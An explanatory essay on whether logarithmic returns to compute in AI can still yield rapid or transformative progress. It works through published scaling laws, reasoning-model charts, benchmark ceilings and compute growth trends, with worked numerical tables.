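# Logarithmic and accelerating progress in AI, and whether slow progress can still transform the world

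## The question, and what the curves measure

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have found that their systems improve fairly predictably as they use more computation and data. Each equal step of improvement takes several times as much of these resources as the step before. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, accepted this in a short essay of February 2025, *Three Observations*, and still forecast huge long-term changes to society and the economy.

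Altman's essay makes three claims. The first is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The second is that the cost of using AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold every twelve months. The third is that the social and economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" is "super-exponential in nature", and from this he concludes that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

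The logarithm claim and the value claim can both be true, because they concern different pairs of quantities. On its own, the value claim sounds like an upheaval, while the logarithm claim sounds like a slowdown. If 10 units of computation produce a score of 1, then 100 units produce a 2 and 1,000 produce a 3. Each further point takes ten times as much computation, and before long the next one costs more than anyone can pay.

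People who argue about AI progress often confuse three relations. The first is capability against resources, or how much better a system gets when its makers spend more. The second is capability against time, or how much better this year's best systems are than last year's. The third is effect on the world against capability, or how much laboratories, firms and households change when systems improve by a given amount. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord separates them in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He finds progress impressive against time but unimpressive against resources, and adds that real-world effects may grow much faster than the technical measures.

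### Inputs and measures

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training compute is the amount used to train a model. According to *The Scaling Paradox*, OpenAI used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so each model took roughly 70 times as much as the one before.

Inference compute is what the finished model uses while it answers or acts. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord likens training to an employee's years of education and inference to the hours the employee gets for each task. A crude way to use more inference compute is to run the same model a thousand times on one problem and keep the best answer. This takes a thousand times the compute and leaves the model unchanged.

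On the output side, the most direct measure is loss, and lower is better. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one quarter gives 1.39, and certainty in the right token gives zero.

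Loss doesn't directly measure how useful a model is, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score, such as 60 correct out of 100. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced a measure called time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which converts benchmark results into hours and minutes. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In the paper, 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long, so the same model would complete about 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person twelve minutes.

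### The shapes

Returns are logarithmic when multiplying the input by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the output, as with the scores of 1, 2 and 3 above. Growth is exponential when adding a fixed amount to the input multiplies the output by a fixed factor, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. Each relation is the inverse of the other, so if capability is the logarithm of cost, cost is exponential in capability.

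Under a power law, doubling the output always requires multiplying the input by the same factor. With an exponent of one half, that factor is four, and a hundredfold increase in input gives ten times the output. Under logarithmic returns, the factor grows with each doubling. If every tenfold increase in compute adds one point to a score, going from 1 to 2 takes ten times the compute, from 2 to 4 a hundred times, and from 4 to 8 ten thousand times. The distinction matters because the published scaling laws describe loss as a power law of compute, with a very small exponent, while Altman's claim is about a logarithm.

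A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve. At equal steps it might run 2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95, 98. The first few values more than double each time, the middle ones rise by a nearly constant amount, and the last ones rise more and more slowly towards a ceiling of 100. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, by Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of the total number of cases in an epidemic. The beginning of such a curve is hard to tell from an exponential. Scores on any benchmark with a maximum must also flatten sooner or later, and a model whose score rises only from 95 to 98 may still have room to improve in ways the test can't measure.

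### Why both axes need names

Words like "linear" and "exponential" describe how one quantity changes with another, so they are meaningless unless both quantities are specified. eWeek, a technology news site, reported in its summary of Altman's essay that intelligence follows the logarithm of resources and, two sentences later, that OpenAI's models have "seen exponential growth in capability over time". If both statements use the same scale of capability, they can both be true only if resources grew as the exponential of an exponential. A reader who doesn't notice the switch from resources to time may wrongly conclude that logarithmic growth is rapid.

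Charts make the confusion worse. A straight line shows a linear relation on ordinary axes, but it shows exponential growth if the vertical axis is logarithmic, so that each gridline stands for ten times the one below. It shows logarithmic returns if only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, and a power law if both are. Ord complains in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that readers are used to logarithmic vertical axes from charts of Moore's law, the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, where the straight line understates the progress. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, its charts instead had a logarithmic horizontal axis with no numbers on it. A straight line on such a chart makes the result look better than it is, because each equal step along the axis takes several times as much compute as the last.

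The vertical axis is harder to name because capability has no natural unit. METR's time horizons grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale and finds a linear rise over much the same period, although its method doesn't use dates or compute. Epoch AI uses that approach for its Capabilities Index (ECI), on which, in theory, a ten-point jump should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis objects that this equality comes from the statistical model behind the index, not from the AI systems themselves. He writes in *General capability* (2026) that the steady line of the ECI and the steep curve of the time horizons are "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis".

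Lewis's point applies to Altman too, since the essay gives no unit for intelligence. Someone could choose a different scale and turn his logarithm into a power law without disputing any measurement. But his claim about value would then change to compensate, so the relation between what people spend and the value the world gets, which the argument about upheaval depends on, would stay the same.

### Putting the relations together

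Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer multiplies its compute by ten every year and that capability follows the logarithm.

| Year | Compute | Capability | Value, if each point doubles it | Value, if the multiplier grows (5, 10, 20, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 50 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 5 | 16 | 40,000 |

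Capability shows severe diminishing returns when plotted against compute, but rises by a steady one point a year when plotted against time. If compute after *t* years is *C*₀ × *g*ᵗ, its logarithm is log *C*₀ + *t* log *g*, which is a straight line in *t*. Progress can therefore stay steady despite poor returns for as long as the inputs keep multiplying.

If each point of capability doubles value, value grows exponentially with capability and also with time, but ten times the compute yields only twice the value. In general, if each point multiplies value by *b*, value is proportional to compute raised to the power log₁₀ *b*. Doubling gives an exponent of about 0.3. Value grows faster than spending only if *b* exceeds ten, the factor by which the cost of each point rises. Exponential growth in value is therefore not enough to justify Altman's conclusion about investment.

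Super-exponential value would be enough, given time. It means that the multiplier keeps growing, as in the last column, where each extra point takes ten times the compute. The first extra point multiplies value by five, the second by ten, and every later one by more than ten. Ord allows for something similar in *The Scaling Paradox*, where he says that if financial returns rise faster than in proportion to resources, a handful of companies would each invest as much as they could. Altman's argument therefore depends mostly on value growing super-exponentially rather than just exponentially. Whether it does so in any real economy is an empirical question, and his essay offers no data on it.

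Altman does offer data for the price claim. The price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Moore's law, by comparison, is a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6-fold a year. A falling price shifts the whole capability curve without changing its shape. On the invented scale above, a tenfold fall each year would let a developer with a fixed budget gain one point a year, if training costs fell as fast as the price of use. Altman's figure covers only the price of use.

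### Where people stand

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the wider debate into "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will do so. They argue that the two camps disagree less about the machines than about how technology develops across history. There are four common positions on what diminishing returns imply, and a person can hold more than one because they concern different relations.

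Some think the returns are too poor for AI to progress far. Computer scientists usually consider a problem intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow exponentially, and Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that each halving of a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. A forum post, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, interpreted him as saying that progress will stall fairly soon unless AI speeds up its own research or someone finds a new way to scale. Ord's own forecast was milder. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026, he guessed that scaling would become about half as important to progress as it had been since 2020, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+", but said new methods might take over.

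Others, including Altman, hold that steady progress is enough to change everything. Ord argues that early believers in scaling, such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, saw that a large company could afford even a system costing thousands of times more than any experiment then on record, and that a system able to replace more than half of human labour might repay the expense. The argument would be stronger if much of the value came only once AI passed some threshold. The same forum post points out that a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem could matter enormously, even if the returns had looked dismal as spending rose from $100 to $100,000.

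A third group holds that progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, with a trend two to three times as fast among reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before they answer. The three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so the finding may not apply to other work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long made a broader version of the claim, in which each technology levels off in an S-curve and a steeper one succeeds it. The historian Henry Adams, whom Fisher and Severini recall as a forerunner, went further. In 1904 he took the doubling rate of coal extraction as his guide to technological change in general, later extended the law to "Thought", and predicted "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. His curve was decent for coal, but he had no good reason to apply it to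 technology in general or to thought.

Finally, capability may rise quickly while society absorbs it slowly. Altman accepts much of this: "The world will not change all at once; it never does." He expected people to spend 2025 much as they had spent 2024, and he compares AI to the transistor, which spread through almost all of the economy. Lewis notes that by August 2026 the revenue and capital spending of AI companies were growing roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment was still hard to see.

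## What more compute and data buy

Published scaling laws relate a language model's loss to the compute used to train it, the amount of training text and the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Researchers find these laws by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. Different experiments give different slopes, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such a law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

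### The first laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, on web pages linked from Reddit. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. When only one input was in short supply, the loss fell as a power law of that input, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute.

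An exponent of 0.050 means that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and multiplying it by ten lowers the loss by 11%. The relation held while compute grew by a factor of a hundred million. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve flattening, although they wrote that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

The compute law assumes that the developer allocates each compute budget well. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. With a fixed budget, the developer must therefore choose between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised that, given ten times the compute, developers should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. According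 to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

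Hoffmann and colleagues also proposed a formula with three parts:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*E* is a floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a writer can continue most sentences in more than one way. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. The published fit has a floor of 1.69 and exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. It gives the following values for the two models.

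| Model | Floor | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher was so large that the size term in its predicted loss was close to zero, while the data term was still big. Chinchilla's smaller size raised the size term a little, but its additional training data lowered the data term by more.

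Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to two features of the earlier experiments. Kaplan's group had used the same number of training tokens and the same learning-rate schedule for every model, which understates how well short training runs can do. Many of its models were also small, with fewer than 100 million parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to a difference in how the groups counted parameters. Kaplan's group left out the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens, while Hoffmann's group included them.

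The newer fit was also flawed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the three-part formula. They got a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's group confirmed that the error arose because their fitting program had stopped too early. The correction strengthened their practical advice, because the corrected fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they had used for Chinchilla, whereas the faulty fit implied about 70.

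Developers no longer always aim for that ratio. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson note in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that a company may train a small model well past the optimum, or train it to imitate a larger one, so that it costs less to run. Training compute then reduces running costs as well as loss, and a law that predicts only loss leaves out part of the benefit.

### Ord's million, and what happens in other units

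In *The Scaling Paradox*, written for Forethought, Ord says that each halving of the loss takes about a million times as much compute. This follows from Kaplan's exponent of 0.050. Since 0.050 is one twentieth, halving the loss requires doubling the compute twenty times, and 2²⁰ is about a million. The first chart in Kaplan's paper shows the loss falling from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute needed rises as the 20th power of accuracy, the parameters as the 13th and the data as the 11th, whereas computer scientists rarely see powers above three.

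Ord also explains why the original charts looked so encouraging. Both axes are logarithmic, and the plotting software cropped them so that each line runs from corner to corner, which would make any power law look equally steep. The horizontal axis covers many orders of magnitude, while the vertical axis covers about half of one.

Under the Hoffmann formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94, because half of that is 0.97, which is below the floor of 1.69. But a developer can only work on the reducible loss, the part above the floor, and halving that takes far less compute.

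Halving the size term takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving both terms takes 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91, times as much compute. Reducible loss therefore falls as compute to the power 0.154, an exponent three times as large as Kaplan's.

| What the developer wants to halve | Fit | Compute needed |
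|---|---|---|
| Total loss, with no floor in the formula | Kaplan and colleagues | about 1,000,000 times |
| Total loss, starting from Chinchilla | Hoffmann and colleagues | impossible |
| Reducible loss | Hoffmann and colleagues, exponents as published | about 91 times |
| Reducible loss | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded exponents | about 88 times |
| Reducible loss | Besiroglu and colleagues | about 49 times |

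Each halving still requires a large increase in compute. At 91 times each, three halvings require about 750,000 times the compute, so the millionfold increase that produces one halving on Ord's measure produces roughly three on this one. The comparison is imperfect because the two laws come from different models and training recipes and use different formulas.

The floor is also uncertain. It has to be estimated, and the two fits to largely the same experiments put it at 1.69 and 1.82. That gap is about half of Chinchilla's reducible loss under the first fit. Measuring progress by the distance to the floor therefore becomes less reliable as models get closer to it.

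Ord thought Hoffmann's paper made things worse, because its curve of loss against compute bends on a chart with two logarithmic axes, so each improvement takes more compute than a power law would predict. This is correct for total loss, but a floor below which loss can't fall would produce the same bend, and subtracting that floor leaves a straight line. The same measurements can therefore support "worse than a power law" for total loss and "a power law with a better exponent" for loss above the floor.

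Another common unit is perplexity, which for losses like these is *e* raised to the power of the loss. It gives the number of equally likely options that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. A loss of 6 corresponds to about 403 options and a loss of 3 to about 20. Ord's halving of the loss, which takes a million times the compute, is therefore also a twentyfold reduction in perplexity.

None of these units is the true one, because people use models for their answers, and the same drop in loss can improve those answers by different amounts. Between Gopher and Chinchilla, the predicted loss falls by less than 3% and the reducible loss by about a fifth, yet the exam score rose by more than seven points. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason why small differences in loss might matter. Only a few of the tokens in a large body of text involve elementary arithmetic, but a model must learn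 the rules of arithmetic to predict them.

More compute and data can also bring little practical improvement. Ord has imagined a model trained on Wikipedia plus an endless supply of nursery rhymes, whose loss would keep falling while its practical abilities stayed the same. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed press reports that OpenAI had been disappointed by GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the compute of GPT-4. He thought the reports were right but acknowledged that people dispute them. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed that sceptics of larger training runs had probably been right. He added that people who were pessimistic about AI progress as a whole had mostly been wrong, because companies kept finding other things to scale.

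### Reasoning models and their charts

Two of those other things are reinforcement learning and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. It also teaches models to make good use of long chains of intermediate steps, which take more compute at inference, so developers tend to scale the two together.

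OpenAI's charts for o1 plotted accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, against the logarithm of compute, with one chart for reinforcement learning and one for inference. In both, the points lay close to a straight line. The horizontal axes had no numbers, but Ord worked out from the spacing that each covered about a factor of 100. In October 2025 he compared the slopes of the two lines.

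On the inference chart, 100 times the compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. On the reinforcement learning chart, 100 times the compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, which Ord treated as half the slope. At 15 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the compute. That figure is approximate, since calculating directly from the rounded scores of 33% and 66% gives about 4,000. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits the higher figure somewhat better, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

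The unit matters here too. Raising a score from 20% to 80% correct cuts the errors from 80% to 20%, a factor of four. Each halving of the errors takes, on average, ten times the inference compute or 100 times the reinforcement learning compute. That is much less than the millionfold increase needed to halve the loss on general text, although these are errors on a single mathematics test. The straight-line trend can't continue for long, because another 30-point gain from ten times the inference compute would take a model from 80% to 110%.

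Reinforcement learning probably scales worse because the model gets so little feedback. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before learning only whether the result was right or wrong. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as text prediction does.

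Reinforcement learning was worth scaling up at first despite its poor returns, because companies started from almost nothing. Suppose that it takes 1% as much compute as the earlier training on text. Multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. Ord inferred from a chart at the launch of xAI's Grok 4, in July 2025, that xAI had reached this point, though that chart had no numbers on it either. He concluded that the gains available for little extra compute were nearly over. His conclusion depends on later training methods having the same slope as those of 2024 and 2025, and he based it on only a handful of public charts.

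Performance rises more steeply with inference compute than with training compute, but the extra inference has to be paid for again with every question, whereas a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all later uses. Ord gave 80,000 Hours the example of a system two GPT-sized steps beyond GPT-4, with each step worth 100 times the compute. If a developer reached that level through inference alone, each use would cost 10,000 times as much, so work that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000. He also described a preview version of o3 that produced as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on one puzzle, which he thought a person would solve for less than $5. Such prices fall over time, so a high initial price may do more to delay wide use than to prevent it.

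More recent results are mixed. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments on reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Some researchers found that the success rate levelled off, some found that loss fell as a power law, and others found that the quality of the data mattered more than its quantity. On some mathematics and logic problems, accuracy drops as chains of reasoning get longer. Ord's straight lines therefore seem to describe particular models on particular tests.

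Laber and colleagues tested five reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on randomly generated problems of adjustable size, such as adding a list of whole numbers between 0 and 100. For each model, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the list grew. The researchers measured capability by the length scale of that decline, which is roughly the list length a model can typically handle. It rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest.

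So with 47 times the parameters, the lists were about 14 times as long. The fitted exponent was 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85), which means that doubling the parameters made the list about 1.6 times as long. Returns diminished, but far more gently than under a logarithm, where each doubling would add only a fixed number of items. Larger models were less efficient, because they used about as many tokens per correct answer as small ones and needed more compute to produce each token.

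The experiment varied the number of parameters but not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it can't confirm or refute Ord's slopes. The models were small by current standards, and the tasks were simple, with known procedures. The experiment does show how much apparent progress depends on the measure. Accuracy on lists of a fixed length would have flattened near 100% for the better models, while the length of list they could handle was still growing. METR's time horizons apply a related idea to real work.

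### Scores with a maximum

The same problem affects claims that AI has hit a wall. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (December 2025) plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, against training compute and concludes that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only one or two percentage points. Elsewhere he gives gains that fall from about 12 points to 3, then to less than 1. He recommends that investors and companies stop counting on larger models and look for better ways to use existing ones.

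Any score capped at 100% has to flatten eventually, whatever happens to the model's abilities. Shukla's method also assumes this flattening, because he fitted a sigmoid with a limit near 95%, using two models as anchors, and then measured how quickly it levels off. He got similar results at high compute with several other families of curve, but he describes the ones he names only briefly, and any curve that approaches a ceiling will flatten near it.

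Shukla also used the wrong exponent for compute, 0.34, and attributed it to Hoffmann and colleagues. In their formula, 0.34 is the exponent for parameters, and the exponent for compute is about 0.154. The larger exponent makes the loss approach its floor much too quickly as compute grows, so a curve based on it will tend to reach its ceiling too early.

His own figures look different as error rates. He estimates that a score of 90% takes about 10²⁵ FLOP and a score of 95% about 5.6 times as much, which means that 5.6 times the compute halves the number of wrong answers. That may hardly matter to someone who has to check every answer anyway, but it could matter a great deal to someone who wants to leave a system alone with a job of many steps.

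None of this shows that larger models will keep becoming more useful. Shukla could be right about the wall, but we can't test that with a benchmark where scores are already near the maximum. We would need harder questions or a measure with no maximum, such as the length of list above.

### Whether cheap models catch up

In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that if returns diminish, a developer with little money might eventually come close to one with a great deal. Their "meek" developer spends $1,000 on training every year. The leading developer starts with the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, and from better algorithms, which add a factor of 2.8.

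They model loss as 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7, where *C* is effective compute, and follow the two developers over time. The leader pulls ahead at first, but eventually its reducible loss is so small that further spending hardly lowers it, and the shared improvements bring the other developer closer. The gap is widest after a little over three years with their numbers, and would be widest after about ten with Kaplan's smaller exponent.

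Working through their equation gives these values.

| Years | Reducible loss, $1,000 model | Reducible loss, leading model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 |

The difference column supports the authors' view, but the ratio column, calculated from the same equation, shows the cheap model falling ever further behind. Its lag in time also grows, because after ten years it matches where the leader was at year 5.2, and after twenty years where the leader was at year 10.4, which is a lag of about five years and then nearly ten.

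Gundlach and colleagues argue for preferring the difference in loss. They ask how much text an ideal judge would need to tell, with 95% reliability, which of two models predicts human writing better. The answer is inversely proportional to the difference in loss. By their formula, the judge needs about 13 tokens when the gap is widest, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. If a model is meant to produce ordinary text, a user would find it harder and harder to notice what the extra money bought. The argument is weaker for specialised work, and they say a judge who focused on specialised knowledge would need fewer tokens.

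They make a second comparison, between users who only want to run a model. Here the user with the smaller budget catches up faster, because being able to afford to run a model ten times larger gets a user one trained with about 100 times the compute, if its developer followed the Chinchilla recipe. With the price of running a model of a given quality falling ninefold a year, a small fixed budget would eventually pay for running the best model there is.

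Their evidence is mixed. Among commercial models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best MMLU-Pro score moved closer to the best score at any price. That fits the theory, but the leading models were also approaching the maximum score, which would shrink the gap anyway. The authors recognise this general problem and offer the ideal judge partly to avoid it. When they compared open models by number of parameters instead, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

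If they are right, rules based on training compute will become less effective. They expect dangerous abilities to eventually appear in models trained with far less compute than the thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in the United States. They see a "governance window" in which a few large developers have the strongest systems and regulators can still focus on those developers.

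The most serious limitation is that the convergence depends on all models approaching the same fixed target, human text. With reinforcement learning and model-generated text, developers can aim at skills that human writing does not contain, and the authors say they are unsure whether their theoretical model applies there. They are also unsure about games and conflicts, where a small advantage can decide most of the outcomes, so an opponent with a slightly worse AI model may lose nearly every time.

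## How growing inputs keep progress steady, and what happens when they stop growing

Logarithmic returns give steady progress only while compute keeps multiplying. If capability equals a constant *k* times log₁₀ of compute, and compute grows fivefold every year, capability rises by about 0.70*k* a year, because log₁₀ of 5 is about 0.70. The tenth year brings the same gain as the first, but developers must add about two million times as much compute to get it.

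Now suppose that after the first year they can add only as much each year as they added in the first. If they start with 1 unit and add 4 a year, they have 1 + 4*t* units after *t* years, and capability is *k* log₁₀(1 + 4*t*). Capability now rises with the logarithm of time. The table sets *k* to 1.

| Year | Compute, growing fivefold | Capability | Compute, growing by 4 units | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
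| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.70 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.40 | 9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 125 | 2.10 | 13 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 625 | 2.80 | 17 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3.49 | 21 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 4.19 | 25 | 1.40 |
| 7 | 78,125 | 4.89 | 29 | 1.46 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 5.59 | 33 | 1.52 |
| 9 | 1,953,125 | 6.29 | 37 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 6.99 | 41 | 1.61 |

If inputs grow by the same amount each year, the decade brings as much progress as 2.3 years of fivefold annual growth. Capability never reaches a ceiling, but it would take about 2.4 million years to reach 6.99 this way.

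Even a smaller fall in compute growth slows progress. Capability rises half as fast if compute grows 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, and about a fifth as fast if it grows 1.4-fold.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on internet forums, calls AI progress linear because it is logarithmic in resources that are themselves growing exponentially. When funding stops rising steeply, he expects progress to be slower but still linear, rather than to plateau, because each new generation of chips will still do more computation per dollar. He thinks the pace could fall to a third of today's some time after 2029 to 2032. At that pace, the improvement of the last two and a half years would take about eight years.

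In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that scientific progress has been linear even though the number of scientists and engineers grew exponentially and each generation built on the results of the last. He thinks a self-improving AI would stagnate unless someone kept giving it exponentially more computing power. With that, it might make linear progress, or faster-than-linear progress if the resources grew fast enough. If progress were purely logarithmic in resources, exponential growth at any steady rate would produce only linear progress, so he seems to have a milder form of diminishing returns in mind.

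### How fast the inputs are growing

Training compute has grown at close to the rate in the example. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. An earlier study of landmark models, quoted in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025), found that training compute doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010 and every six months from 2010 to 2022.

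Better chips account for only part of this growth. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, the figure in *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, spending on a leading training run has to grow about 2.9- to 3.6-fold a year to supply the rest. Staff numbers have grown more slowly; Whitfill and colleagues use an Epoch AI figure of 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI.

Better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. A developer that learns to reach its old result with a third of the compute has tripled its effective compute. Under logarithmic returns, the gains from compute and algorithms add together. Fivefold growth in compute adds 0.70 points a year and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.48, for a total of 1.18.

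Researchers can't measure algorithmic progress directly, so Whitfill and colleagues infer it from METR's time horizons. By comparing models of different sizes within the same family, they estimate that the time horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.454, so doubling effective compute lengthens it by 37%. For the horizon to double every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year. Training compute grows about fourfold a year, so algorithms must account for the remaining factor of about 3.5.

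The 95% interval around that 3.5 runs from about 2 to about 37, partly because a small error in the exponent changes the result a lot. If the true exponent were 0.35, the same trend would require 30-fold growth in effective compute, and algorithms would have to supply more than a factor of seven. The exponent estimate comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. Whitfill and colleagues include improvements in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. An earlier estimate by Anson Ho and others leaves these out but gives a similar figure. Post-training can make a model much better at mathematics while hardly changing how well it predicts ordinary text, so the answer depends on whether researchers measure the compute needed to reach a given loss or to finish a given job.

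### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the initial stage of training on a large body of text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives their log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss, on the company's internal codebase. The last column below converts it to perplexity.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
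|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began to produce "groundbreaking results" on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| The range where Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The loss didn't fall steadily between these points. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and became steep in 2026. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automating the research.

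The flat years fit what outsiders know about OpenAI's spending. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Companies had found that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning gave them larger gains per dollar. Pachocki notes that reasoning step by step doesn't lower a model's perplexity, even though it greatly increases what the model can do. So OpenAI's products improved a great deal while this measure hardly moved. Overall progress looked steady partly because companies switched from one input to another.

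Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Zvi thinks this unlikely but possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text to test on. Zvi also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer fits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a loss of 0.91 becomes 1.01 without any change in the quality of the predictions. This increase is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so an uncorrected change could hide several years of real improvement.

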